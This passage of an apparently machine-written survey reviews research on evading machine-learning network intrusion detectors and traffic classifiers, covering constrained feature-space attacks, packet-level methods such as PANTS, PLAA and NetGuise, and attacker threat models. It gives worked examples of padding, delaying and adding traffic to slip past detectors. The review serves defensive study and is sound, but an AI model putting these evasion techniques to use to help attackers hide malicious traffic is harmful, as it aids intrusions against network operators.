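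For a rule such as mean = bytes / packets, FENCE changes the bytes, holds the packets fixed and recalculates the mean. The result is always consistent, but the attack can move in the wrong direction because it uses only the gradient of the representative feature, here bytes. In the linear detector from the FGSM example, bytes have a weight of −1, so the attack would raise them. Going from 6,000 to 8,000 bytes raises the mean to 800, and since the mean has a weight of +3, the alarm score rises from 0.24 to 0.54.

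The attack would also need to count the effect that bytes have through the mean. In the scaled columns, the combined slope is −1 + 3 × 4/3 = +3, so the attacker should lower the bytes. This leads to the 4,300-byte row that the filtering example missed.

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on two detectors of the Neris botnet in CTU-13. The first classified single connections, to which the attacker could add packets, bytes and time. FENCE evaded it every time at an L2 distance of 2, but the detector was fairly weak, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.70. Changing random columns by random amounts evaded it 73% of the time.

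The second detector had an F1 score of 0.97. It read 756 statistics summarising all of a computer's connections over one minute, with separate totals, minimums and maximums for each of 17 common ports and for all other ports combined. FENCE treated each port's statistics as a family, with the number of packets sent as its representative. The attack reached 99% success at a distance of 16, while the random attacks did poorly. The chance that the detector ranked a random malicious row above a random benign one fell from 0.93 at a distance of 8 to 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12.

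An attacker can change these summaries without touching the malicious connections. In one example, FENCE added 12 TCP connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The log entry printed for them has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each over 432 seconds. The botnet's original connections continued as before. Adding connections resembles adding unused code to an Android app more closely than any change inside a single flow could, and it makes the claim that the attack still works fairly convincing.

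The traffic is less convincing because Chernikova and Oprea assumed, for simplicity, that the server receiving the extra connections never answers. A normal TCP sender waits for an answer before it sends data. The botnet's logs include a one-sided TCP record like this, so such traffic is possible, but an attacker would need software that builds the packets directly. If the server did answer, the columns for received traffic would change.

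### Turning rules into penalties

FENCE needs an update procedure for each kind of dependency. Simonetto and colleagues instead translated every rule into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows as the row gets further from satisfying it. If a rule requires two expressions to be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them. If a rule sets an upper limit, the penalty is the amount by which the row exceeds it. Joining two rules with "and" adds their penalties, and joining them with "or" takes the smaller one.

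Their Constrained PGD (C-PGD) subtracts the penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD tries to raise:

loss(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω), summed over all rules ω in Ω.

Suppose an attack on the example flow has reached a row with 11 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 590. The rule "mean times packets equals bytes" requires 6,490 bytes, so the penalty is the difference, 490. The attack can reduce the penalty by lowering the mean, removing packets or adding bytes, and the gradient of the classifier's loss influences which of these it does. A repair step can then remove the remaining error by setting the mean to 6,000/11, or about 545.5.

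The penalty depends on how the user writes the rule. For the same row, "mean equals bytes divided by packets" is off by 44.5, and "packets equals bytes divided by mean" is off by 0.83. The formula adds penalties without weighting them, so a rule written the first way could outweigh everything else in the loss, while the same rule written the second way might hardly matter. Rescaling the columns reduces this problem but does not remove it.

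The repair also depends on how the rule is written. Recalculating the bytes instead of the mean would give 6,490 bytes and a mean of 590. If the rate also changes to match the 11 packets, the example detector scores this row at 0.26 and the row with a mean of 545.5 at 0.20. Both rows are consistent, but only the second improves on the original flow's score of 0.24.

C-PGD succeeded on only 9.85% of the credit rows and on none of the botnet rows, where it never satisfied all the rules at once. One difficulty is that a rule multiplying two columns can give a penalty with misleading gradients. C-PGD leaves such rules out of the gradient and relies on repair to satisfy them.

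Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that the search was also part of the problem. C-PGD shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, regardless of progress. Their Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) starts with large steps and halves them only when progress stalls. It carries part of each change into the next, and it runs once from the original row and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it repairs any column that a rule defines by a formula, such as a mean.

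These changes made a large difference on some data. C-PGD lowered the accuracy of a transformer that detected phishing addresses from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%. Across four datasets and five kinds of neural network, CAPGD succeeded on every row where C-PGD had, and on 6,597 rows where both C-PGD and LowProFool, another gradient attack for tables, had failed.

The repair step mattered only on the credit data, where removing it raised one network's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%. This makes sense because the credit rules include formulas, such as the one for the instalment, while many of the phishing rules are limits or conditions that the step doesn't handle.

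### Evolving rows instead of following gradients

MOEVA, the other attack that Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a genetic search. It starts with many copies of the original row, which satisfies the rules because it came from real traffic. In each round, it combines columns from pairs of rows and makes random changes to the columns the attacker controls. It then measures the model's confidence that each new row is malicious, the row's distance from the original and its total penalty. It keeps rows that no other row matches or beats on all three measures.

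This lets a useful invalid row survive for a while. Suppose one row has a confidence of 0.4 and a penalty of 490, and another has a confidence of 0.7 and no penalty. If they are equally far from the original, neither is better on every measure, so the search can keep both, and a later round may combine the low confidence of one with the validity of the other. An attempt counts as a success only if the final row has no penalty, is within the budget and gets the wrong label.

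MOEVA needs the model's scores but no gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles. Searching without gradients takes many queries. The 2024 experiments used 100 rounds of 100 new rows, or about 10,000 model evaluations for each row under attack.

Simonetto and colleagues reported a 100% success rate for MOEVA on the 389 botnet rows where PGD with a solver had failed completely. Against a Random Forest trained on the same data, its success rate was only 5.41%. The validity rules explain little of this difference, because MOEVA fooled the forest on only 7.62% of attempts even when invalid rows counted.

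Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed. This helps because the two attacks succeed on partly different rows, and CAPGD takes seconds while MOEVA takes a minute or more. CAA was up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* has since used both CAPGD and CAA to test models pretrained for tables in general.

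*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes MOEVA as the slower but more effective half of CAA, and the botnet results bear this out. The table gives each network's accuracy on malicious rows, in per cent:

| Network | Before the attack | After CAPGD | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
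| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

CAPGD had no effect on any of the five networks, so all of CAA's success here came from MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues counted an invalid output as a correct classification. A reader therefore can't tell from the CAPGD column whether a network resisted valid rows or the attack never found any.

Some of the remaining accuracy is also due to the search being short. With 200 rounds of MOEVA instead of 100, the accuracy of RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 rounds it fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG still resisted the attack at 1,000 rounds. They may be robust within these rules, or fooling them may require a different attack.

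Gradients can still be useful on this data. FENCE also follows them, and it reached 99% success on the same 756 statistics. The networks and distance limits differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that moving linked columns together can work where adding up 360 penalties does not.

### Learning the rules from data

People wrote the rules for all these attacks by hand. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues instead learned theirs from the data, using an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that some row in the data breaks.

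Suppose the data contains SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. The candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP" fails because DNS also runs over UDP. The rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP" holds, which means SSH runs only over TCP. To handle numerical columns, Sheatsley and colleagues first divided them into ranges.

A setting controls how many values of a column each rule can list. If rules can list nearly all of them, the algorithm memorises the data and accepts only rows it has already seen. Sheatsley and colleagues allowed only one value per column, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. In the example with three services, no rule limited to one value per column survives, so the attacker could send SSH over UDP.

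They applied the method to NSL-KDD and a set of phishing websites. Because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, they cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. For phishing, they used 10 features. This gave 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for phishing. They also kept each altered row within the values seen for its own class, so that a flood of junk traffic, for example, would still look like one.

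Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples produced by PGD violated the learned rules. They then used a solver to turn the invalid examples into valid rows, which raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. They concluded that constraints make a model more robust.

The 34% figure is for phishing, and it reflects PGD more than the detector. The solver could change at most two of the ten columns (20%), although PGD had already altered many more. The solver failed on about 40% of the phishing examples, and each failure counted as a correct classification, so these failures alone could account for most or all of the gain.

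Constrained Saliency Projection, an attack from the same paper, changes one column at a time, as JSMA does. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

### Why the same group reached opposite conclusions

In their constrained-domain study of 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded that constraints do not make a detector robust, because their attacks caused misclassification rates above 95%. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a later version of that study, kept the conclusion. The two projects differed in almost everything that could affect the result:

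| | Constrained-domain study | Learned-constraints study |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Which values occur with each protocol | Thousands of rules across all columns |
| Data | NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, full set of features | NSL-KDD with 11 features, phishing with 10 |
| Main attack | Adaptive JSMA, which changes few columns | PGD, which changes many |
| When the rules apply | At every step | After the search |
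| Limits for each class | None | Values must occur in the original class |

Adaptive JSMA can raise or lower any column, and it adjusts the rest of the row when a change requires it. If it switches a UDP flow to FTP, a service that the data contains only with TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets every column that doesn't occur with TCP to zero. The search then continues from the corrected row. On one NSL-KDD network, it succeeded on at least 99% of the rows in every attack class and changed about four columns on average. (The later version prints 3.99% for one class, apparently a misprint for "3: 99%".)

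Those successes depended on permissive rules. In nearly all the altered NSL-KDD rows, the attack had set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of accesses to certain files, because both are much more common in benign rows. The rules allowed this even though an attacker can't break into a mail server over a chat service. The later project's limits for each class would block the switch to IRC for any attack class that never used it.

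Sheatsley and colleagues recognised that changing the wrong features could stop an attack from working, so they also froze random sets of features. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and was still just under 50% with five. This shows that the detector's weakness extends beyond a few features. It is weaker evidence that attacks would keep working, because the features a particular attack depends on are not a random set.

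The two conclusions are compatible. A general-purpose attack followed by a limited repair often fails under constraints, but a search designed around those constraints can still find many rows that satisfy them. The failures of the general-purpose attack therefore don't show that constraints protect a detector from an attacker who adapts. Finding rows that satisfy the constraints also doesn't show that those rows describe working attacks.

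### Missing rules and false rules

Rules learned from data can be too loose, because the algorithm failed to learn a real constraint, or too strict, because it learned a pattern that holds in the data only by coincidence.

The rules learned for NSL-KDD included real constraints, such as the rule that a rejected TCP connection transfers no data, but also patterns that came from particular attacks. In one such pattern, failed connections to a certain service were always spread across several destinations, because nearly all such flows in the data came from probes, in which an attacker scans many machines. No protocol requires failed connections to be spread out, and an attacker could easily direct them all at one machine.

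When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the NSL-KDD training rows alone, they got 5,874 rules, which rejected 401 real test rows, or 1.7%. Learning from the full dataset left 5,330 rules, so the test rows apparently disproved more than 500. There may be more false rules that no test row happened to break. These errors appeared even in the setting that gives the attacker the most freedom, so the rules were too strict in some places and probably too loose in others.

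More data helps remove rules that hold only by coincidence, but it can also remove real constraints. Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule after a single violation, so one faulty record is enough to delete a rule that holds for all real traffic. This is a serious concern with datasets such as the original CIC-IDS2017, where the extraction tool miscalculated some features.

### Database rules and a better projection

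Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *CaFA* with methods from database research. They mined denial constraints, which are rules listing conditions that can't all hold for a pair of rows. They allowed each rule a small share of violations so that a few faulty records wouldn't eliminate a good rule.

A denial constraint for flows might rule out any pair in which one flow has fewer packets than the other and lasts longer, yet has a higher packet rate. Suppose an attack stretches the example flow to 2.5 seconds but leaves its rate at 5 packets per second. If the data contains a real flow with 11 packets in 2.4 seconds, that flow's rate is about 4.6. The altered flow has fewer packets over a longer time but a higher rate, so it breaks the rule. The rule catches this error without containing the formula for the rate, but it needs a suitable flow in the data for comparison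 and could miss a smaller error in the rate.

CaFA mines these rules in advance and then attacks in two stages. The first is TabPGD, a version of PGD that respects each column's type and range and is designed to make small changes to few columns. A solver then moves the result to a row that satisfies the mined rules, using heuristics that help preserve the wrong label. The failed combination of PGD and a solver used the same order, but TabPGD's rows break fewer rules than PGD's, so the solver has less to change.

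Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran TabPGD with Valiant's rules instead of their own. It produced valid adversarial rows in up to 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% for earlier attacks. They present this as evidence against the 2021 conclusion that constraints make models robust, and it supports the view that much of the apparent protection came from using an unsuitable attack.

Of the two kinds of rules, denial constraints struck the better balance between rejecting impossible rows and accepting real ones. In a phishing test, attackers could turn rows that satisfied these constraints into real web pages more successfully than rows from earlier methods. That is better evidence of realisability than a count of satisfied rules, but a web page is easier to build with chosen features than a network flow, whose features also depend on how another machine responds.

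## Turning altered features into working traffic

A row of altered features can satisfy every rule an experimenter wrote and still match no packet sequence the attacker could produce, because the attacker starts from a particular flow and can change it only in certain ways.

Suppose the longest gap between packets in the example flow was 0.3 seconds, because the server took that long to answer a request. An attack on the row changes the longest gap to 0.25 seconds and leaves the 10 packets and 2-second duration unchanged. The new values are consistent, since nine gaps that add up to 2 seconds average about 0.22 seconds, which is below 0.25. But an attacker who can only delay packets can't make the server answer sooner. The row doesn't record which side caused the longest gap, so no rule that checks only the row's values could catch the problem.

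Even when the attacker finds packets that come close to the target row, side-effect features may cause the detector to flag the traffic again. A long delay can also take the connection past the extraction tool's time limit, so that the tool writes two rows where the attacker planned one. The experimenter therefore has to rerun feature extraction on the finished packets and give the result to the detector before counting a success.

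### A solver that looks for packets

Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, combined an ordinary attack on a row of features with a search for packets. Their tool, PANTS, uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical formulas or establishes that none exist. PANTS is intended for network operators, who can also retrain their classifiers on the results.

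PANTS works in five steps:

1. It extracts the features of the original packets and runs PGD or ZOO on the row, which gives a target value for each feature.
2. It ranks the features by how far the attack moved them, after scaling.
3. It takes the top feature and asks the solver for packets that produce the target value and obey a fixed set of rules.
4. If such packets exist, PANTS keeps that target and adds the next one. If not, it drops the target and tries the next. It continues until it has tried a set number of features, by default about half of them.
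5. It extracts features from each packet sequence the solver found and gives them to the classifier. The attack succeeds only if the label is wrong.

The fixed rules cover the protocol, what the attacker can do, and the service the flow must still provide. For example, delaying the packets of an internet call might make a classifier mistake it for web browsing, but the call would be unusable, so a rule can limit the total delay. PANTS may drop requirements from the first attack, but it never drops these rules.

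In an example flow of three packets, the attacker sends 200 bytes, the server replies with 1,000 bytes 0.1 seconds later, and the attacker sends 300 bytes 0.3 seconds after that. The attacker may pad and delay packets but add no more than 20% to the flow's duration. The first attack requires three changes, in order of importance: a mean packet size of 600 bytes instead of 500, a longest gap of 0.25 seconds instead of 0.3, and a duration of 0.44 seconds instead of 0.4.

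The solver can meet the first target by adding 300 bytes of padding. It can't meet the second, because the 0.3-second gap can only grow, so PANTS drops that target and moves on to the third. With a and b as the padding on the attacker's two packets and d as the delay before the last one, the formulas are then:

(200 + a + 1,000 + 300 + b) / 3 = 600

0.1 + 0.3 + d = 0.44

a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, d ≥ 0

200 + a ≤ 1,500 and 300 + b ≤ 1,500

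d ≤ 0.2 × 0.4

The first two lines come from the attack, and the rest are rules, including the usual limit of 1,500 bytes per packet. One solution is a = 200, b = 100 and d = 0.04. The new packets have 400, 1,000 and 400 bytes, and feature extraction gives the requested mean and duration. But the longest gap is now 0.34 seconds, although the attack was meant to shorten it. Running the classifier on the new row is the only way to tell whether the other two changes outweigh this one.

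PANTS never drops a target once it has accepted it, so an early target can rule out several later ones that together would have mattered more. The solver also returns only some of the packet sequences that fit. An evading version of a flow may therefore exist even if PANTS fails to find one.

The formulas for long flows take too long to solve. When the solver exceeds its time limit, PANTS cuts the flow into pieces and solves each one separately. This makes some targets approximate. For example, PANTS divides a target duration evenly among the pieces and doesn't try to match the number of distinct packet sizes. The final extraction step catches any resulting errors.

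Extra packets cause a similar difficulty, because the solver has to run once for each way of placing them. With j extra packets at most and k original ones, the number of runs is

Σ C(m + k, m), summed from m = 0 to j.

There are 1 + 5 + 15 = 21 ways to place up to two extra packets among four original ones, and more than 10²² ways to place up to 20 among 100. PANTS therefore adds packets only at the end of each piece.

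### How often PANTS finds an evading flow

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on recognising VPN traffic, identifying which of 18 mobile apps produced a flow, and inferring the quality of a video call, but not on intrusion detection. For each task they trained four models. A simple neural network and a Random Forest took computed features as input, while a transformer and a convolutional network took the sizes and directions of up to 400 packets and the gaps between them.

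The study also compared two attackers. The end-host attacker controls one of the two communicating machines and can delay its packets by up to 20% of the flow's duration, add up to 20 packets, and pad up to 20% of the existing ones. The in-path attacker controls a device between the two machines, such as a router, and can only delay packets in one direction, with the same limit on delay.

One of the two main baselines was Amoeba (Liu, Diallo and Patras, 2023), which was designed to get traffic past censorship systems. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Amoeba chooses a size and delay for one packet at a time, and learns how to choose them from the classifier's decisions alone. It may pad or split a packet, as long as the resulting packets can carry all the original data. For example, a 600-byte packet could become two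 400-byte packets, but not a single 500-byte packet.

The other baseline, BAP, comes from *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020). BAP computes one set of changes in advance and applies it to every flow, so it can alter live traffic without knowing which packets will come next. After each adjustment in training, "remapping functions" bring the altered traffic back within chosen network constraints. BAP needs gradients, so Jin and Apostolaki could run it only on the transformer and the convolutional network.

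The success rate is the share of original flows for which a method found an evading version within the limits. PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba and 10.31% for BAP. The paper also describes PANTS as 70% more likely than Amoeba, and twice as likely as BAP, to find adversarial examples. The medians imply larger advantages, of 80% over Amoeba and more than three times over BAP, so the paper's figures were presumably calculated differently. The comparison with Amoeba also favours PANTS because PANTS has full access to the model.

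Success rates differed widely between models, which the median doesn't show. For app identification with an end-host attacker, PANTS succeeded on 99.8% of flows against the transformer, 94.25% against the convolutional network, 81.12% against the simple neural network and 66.5% against the Random Forest. The two highest rates were against the transformer and the convolutional network, which read packets directly. This may be because the solver has fewer linked quantities to reconcile when there are no computed features, or because some models are more fragile than others. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

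The in-path attacker did much worse. On the same task, PANTS's success rate stayed below 40% against all four models when it could only delay packets. However, its lead over Amoeba was larger, as PANTS was typically twice as likely to succeed for the in-path attacker and 51% more likely for the end-host attacker. A systematic search seems to help most when few evading flows exist.

Jin and Apostolaki describe the resulting flows as realisable because the solver enforces the attacker's limits. The claim is convincing for an attacker who only delays packets a little. It is weaker for one who adds packets, because the formulas leave the other machine's traffic unchanged from the recording. A real TCP receiver would normally acknowledge at least some of the added packets, which would change the counts and gaps in the other direction. The 20% limits are also only a proxy for usable service, and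 Jin and Apostolaki did not run the altered flows on a live network to check that the service stayed usable.

### Starting from the packets

PANTS first sets the target feature values and then searches for packets that match them. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead changes one packet at a time and recomputes the flow's features after each change. Because the features are always computed from a list of packets, contradictions such as a mean that doesn't match the totals can't arise.

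Like Amoeba, PLAA uses reinforcement learning. For each packet, it chooses a header length, payload length, inter-packet gap and set of flags based on the flow's features so far. It rewards changes that make the detector's output look more benign and penalises changes that move the traffic rate away from the original.

PLAA does not change the addresses, ports or protocol. It keeps the original payload and flags but may add to both, and it may lengthen headers. It can also change the gaps between packets freely. Only the penalty limits changes to the traffic rate, so PLAA will change the rate a lot if that helps enough with evasion.

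You et al. tested five kinds of attack against six detectors and reported an average evasion rate of 92.78%, counting only flows the detector had originally caught. The rates ranged from 87.4% for slow denial-of-service attacks against a nearest-neighbours detector to 96.9% for password guessing against logistic regression. Nearest neighbours and Random Forest were the hardest detectors to evade on average, but the differences were small.

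These are good results for evasion, but it is less clear that the attacks would still work. You et al. list a high rate as a requirement for password guessing and a low rate for slow denial of service. Among the flows that evaded detection, the rate differed from the original by an average of 40% to 76% for password guessing, depending on the detector, and by 33% to 63% for slow denial of service. Guessing passwords more slowly still works, though it takes longer. Whether a slow denial-of-service attack still works after such a change depends on the server, and the experiment did not include one.

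Keeping a packet's original flags doesn't guarantee that it will do the same job, because adding other flags can change how the receiver responds. If PLAA added a reset flag to a packet in the middle of a connection, the receiver would normally close the connection. Padding also has to go somewhere that the receiving program will ignore, because extra bytes in a login attempt could change the password being sent.

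The paper's abstract lists CIC-DDoS2019 among its datasets, but the experiments use NSL-KDD instead. You and colleagues say they used the original packet captures as well as the tables, yet the NSL-KDD release has no packets. The port-scan results come from NSL-KDD, so they are hard to interpret as a packet-level attack.

### Padding and delay only

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) allows much smaller changes. It can pad or delay packets but must not change their number, order or direction. By default, padding may add at most 30% to the bytes and delays at most 50% to the duration. The last stage scales every proposed change to fit what remains of these budgets.

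NetGuise, like Amoeba, deals with censorship. The classifiers read only the first 30 packets of a connection, because a censor wants to decide quickly. NetGuise has to make a blocked application look like one particular allowed application, which is harder than causing just any misclassification. Wu and colleagues also counted a flow as a failure if it broke a rule.

When NetGuise had access to all 30 packets before changing any of them, it succeeded on 82.0% of flows from VANT, a VPN traffic dataset, and 81.8% of flows from UTMobileNet, a mobile traffic dataset. Wu and colleagues present these rates as an upper bound. No one could reach them in a live conversation, because the later packets include replies to packets the sender hasn't sent yet.

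Wu and colleagues then required NetGuise to finalise each packet before the next was available. Its average success rate fell to 33.2% on VANT and 5.6% on UTMobileNet. Many packet-level attacks alter a complete recording, so their success rates could also be much lower under this constraint. The size of the drop depends heavily on the traffic. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result on UTMobileNet to how much the first packets of mobile connections vary.

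Wu and colleagues also sent 200 of the altered VANT flows through a small virtual network using tcpreplay, a program that transmits recorded packets. They captured the traffic at the censor's position and classified it again. The replayed flows succeeded 80.1% of the time, while unaltered flows sent through the same network received the target label 3.2% of the time. The success rate of flows that relied on delays fell by about 3 percentage points in the replay, twice the drop for flows that relied on padding, because the network shifted packet timings by around 2 milliseconds.

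A further test sent 20 flows at once through a link of limited capacity. When the original traffic would have filled 75% of the link, padding and altered timing raised this to 92.9%, and no packets were lost. When the original traffic would have filled the link completely, the altered traffic exceeded the link's capacity by 23.7%, and 1.84% of packets were lost. Traffic that works as a single flow can therefore fail when an attacker sends many flows together.

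The results are hard to carry over to intrusion detection for two reasons. First, NetGuise relies on a cooperating relay on the far side of the censor to pad and delay the returning traffic. The victim of a network attack would not do this. Second, an intrusion detector may read the whole flow. When Wu and colleagues retrained a classifier to read 100 packets while NetGuise still changed only the first 30, NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 26.1%.

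### Why one attack has several success rates

Amoeba and BAP appear as baselines in both studies, with very different results. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Test | Amoeba | BAP | PANTS | NetGuise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Apostolaki, median over tasks, models and attackers | 19.57 | 10.31 | 35.31 | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues, VANT, all 30 packets visible | 61.7 | 18.5 | 61.6 (adapted) | 82.0 |
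| Wu and colleagues, VANT, one packet at a time | 13.89 | 15.48 | not tested | 33.20 |

In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of about 94% for Amoeba. They set no upper limit on padding or delay, reasoning that a message keeps its meaning as long as the recipient gets all of it. That is sensible for someone trying to read a blocked website, who may tolerate a slow connection. Jin and Apostolaki's limits on delay and padding rule out many of the changes available to Amoeba, but the two studies also used different tasks and classifiers.

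The ranking of the methods also changes. PANTS was well ahead of Amoeba when it had full access to the target model. Wu and colleagues used an adapted version with access only to a substitute model, and Amoeba matched or beat it on all three of their datasets. Amoeba fell behind BAP on VANT when it had to commit to each packet, even though it could query the classifier and BAP could not.

Wu and colleagues also found that 52.7% of BAP's flows obeyed their rules, compared with 78.5% for Amoeba and 100% for both NetGuise and the adapted PANTS. A method that changes packets instead of features therefore still has to enforce the limits on the attacker while it makes the changes to ensure that its output is valid.

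### Generated rows that resemble real traffic

Another way to avoid strange-looking rows is to use a generative model, which learns from real data to produce new examples that resemble it. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to recover real data from noise in many small steps. At each step, NetDiffuser also uses an attack such as FGSM or PGD to push selected features in a direction that fools the detector. The next step pulls the row back towards normal-looking traffic.

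NetDiffuser works on flow features and does not build packets. It chooses which features it may alter by finding those that correlate only weakly with the others, which is a poor substitute for knowing how the extraction program calculates them. Kumar and colleagues give minimum packet size as an example of a relatively independent feature, while acknowledging that it affects the mean. But a flow's minimum packet size can never exceed its mean packet size, however weakly the two correlate.

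The validity checks are also at the level of rows. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the altered rows were from the originals as a group, compared the correlations between columns, and inspected a sample by hand. On CIC-IDS2017, one such distance, the Wasserstein distance, was 0.0182 for NetDiffuser with FGSM and 0.1466 for FGSM alone, so NetDiffuser's rows resemble real data much more closely. But a set of rows can have the right overall distribution even if many individual rows contain contradictory values.

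The success rates also need careful reading, because Kumar and colleagues measured them after applying MANDA, a program that tries to filter out adversarial examples. With a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, they reported a rate of 47.45% for NetDiffuser with FGSM and 30.18% for FGSM alone. Without the filter, FGSM cut accuracy from 89.12% to 16.43%, while NetDiffuser cut it only to 65.71%. Filtering then lowered accuracy on NetDiffuser's data to 46.84%, so almost half of the reported success came from the filtering step. The experiment is good evidence that NetDiffuser gets past this filter, but it doesn't test whether anyone could send the traffic.

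*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier generative method. It trains one neural network to alter attack rows and a second to tell the altered rows from real ones. The first network has to fool both the second network and the intrusion detector. NIDSGAN never changes the one-hot columns or the features that define the type of attack, and it keeps all other features within the range seen for that type.

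NIDSGAN reached average success rates of 99% when the attacker had full access to the detector's training data, 85% without it, and 70% when the attacker also had very few flows to learn from. These rates are for altered rows of features, and NIDSGAN's rules don't include the arithmetic that links one column to another.

### Four kinds of evidence that traffic still works

The possible evidence that altered traffic still does its job runs from weakest to strongest as follows:

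1. *Argued by construction.* The experimenters explain why their changes should leave the attack intact.
2. *Simulated.* A program builds the packet sequence and checks it against explicit rules or a model of the network, without sending anything.
3. *Replayed from a recording.* The experimenters transmit the altered packets over a real or virtual network and capture what arrives.
4. *Run live.* The altered attack communicates with a host that responds, and the experimenters check whether it has its intended effect.

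Each level can expose errors that earlier ones miss. The Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which was supposed to preserve behaviour by design, shows how unreliable the first level can be.

The five methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it produces | Best evidence that the traffic works |
|---|---|---|
| NetDiffuser | Rows | None for packets; statistical resemblance and inspection of rows |
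| NIDSGAN | Rows | Argued from fixed columns and permitted ranges |
| PLAA | Packet sizes, gaps and flags | Argued by construction, with measurements of how far the traffic changed |
| PANTS | Packet sizes and gaps | Simulated, with a solver enforcing the rules |
| NetGuise | Packet recordings | Replayed through a virtual network |

PLAA simulates evasion, because it recomputes the features from the packets. Its place in the table reflects the weaker support for its claim that the attacks still work.

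A replay can show that network equipment will carry the altered packets, that the timing changes persist in transit and that the detector still mislabels the traffic. NetGuise's replay also confirmed that the recordings were well-formed. Wireshark, a program for inspecting traffic, found no protocol errors in them, and the encrypted connections opened the same way as before.

A replay can't show how the other machine would have responded, because the replies come from the recording. It also keeps sending at the recorded times even when packets go missing, whereas a live TCP sender would slow down.

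Replaying recorded packets against a real server usually doesn't work. Each side of a TCP connection picks a new starting sequence number, and the other side's acknowledgements must be based on that number. The recorded packets acknowledge numbers from the old connection, so the server would not accept them. A replay of Slowloris could therefore deliver every packet without tying up the server.

A live test would need a responding host on an isolated network, a measure of the attack's effect, and a detector that classifies traffic captured during the same run. It would also need the unaltered attack as a control, because if that fails too, the failure of the altered version can't be attributed to the alteration. The result would apply only to that server and network, since a delay that doesn't affect the attack there may exceed a time limit elsewhere.

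None of the five studies includes such a test. Zolbayar and colleagues describe executing the traffic on a network as the last phase of their attack and name several replay tools that could help. They call running those tools on real networks a "complex and lengthy exercise" and leave it to future work.

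## What an attacker can know, change and observe

An altered flow can evade a detector, keep its malicious effect and still pose little danger, because no attacker could have found it. The argument has three premises:

1. Many changes to a malicious flow don't help it evade, and some make it easier to detect. An attacker therefore needs either luck or information about the detector.
2. That information can come from the model itself, from its answers to test traffic, or from a substitute model that behaves similarly.
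3. Some attackers can get one of these, and others can get none.

A success rate applies only to attackers with the same access as the attacker in the experiment. An attack that uses a detector's gradients may succeed on every network flow, but that is little evidence of how well an outsider who has never seen the detector would do.

### Five kinds of power

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) divides an attacker's access into five "powers". It assumes the attacker already controls at least one machine inside the network and wants to go further without being noticed.

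| Power | What it means | How realistic they consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading or altering the data behind the model | Unlikely, since it sits on a restricted machine or with the vendor |
| Feature set | Knowing which features the detector uses | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is hard to get |
| Detection model | Knowing the trained model's internals | Unlikely |
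| Oracle | Seeing the detector's answers to chosen inputs | A little feedback is possible, unlimited feedback is rare |
| Manipulation depth | Changing the traffic, or changing the row directly | Changing traffic is realistic, changing the row is not |

An attacker can realistically know some of the features because detectors tend to use similar ones, and an expert can guess that duration and byte counts are among them. Changing the row of feature values directly is unrealistic because the attacker would have to control the defender's extraction program. An attacker with that much control would have simpler ways to avoid an alarm.

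Apruzzese and colleagues rank attacks as most realistic when the attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. These rankings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often real attackers gain each kind of access.

Apruzzese and colleagues then classified published attacks up to March 2021. Of the 39 entries, 34 changed rows and only 5 changed traffic. Eighteen gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, and twelve let the attacker query the detector, seven of them without limit. Only one entry, a 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, fits the most realistic profile. It lowered a detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that few papers assumed conditions like those of a real network, although recent ones were improving.

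### Why the detector's answer is hard to see

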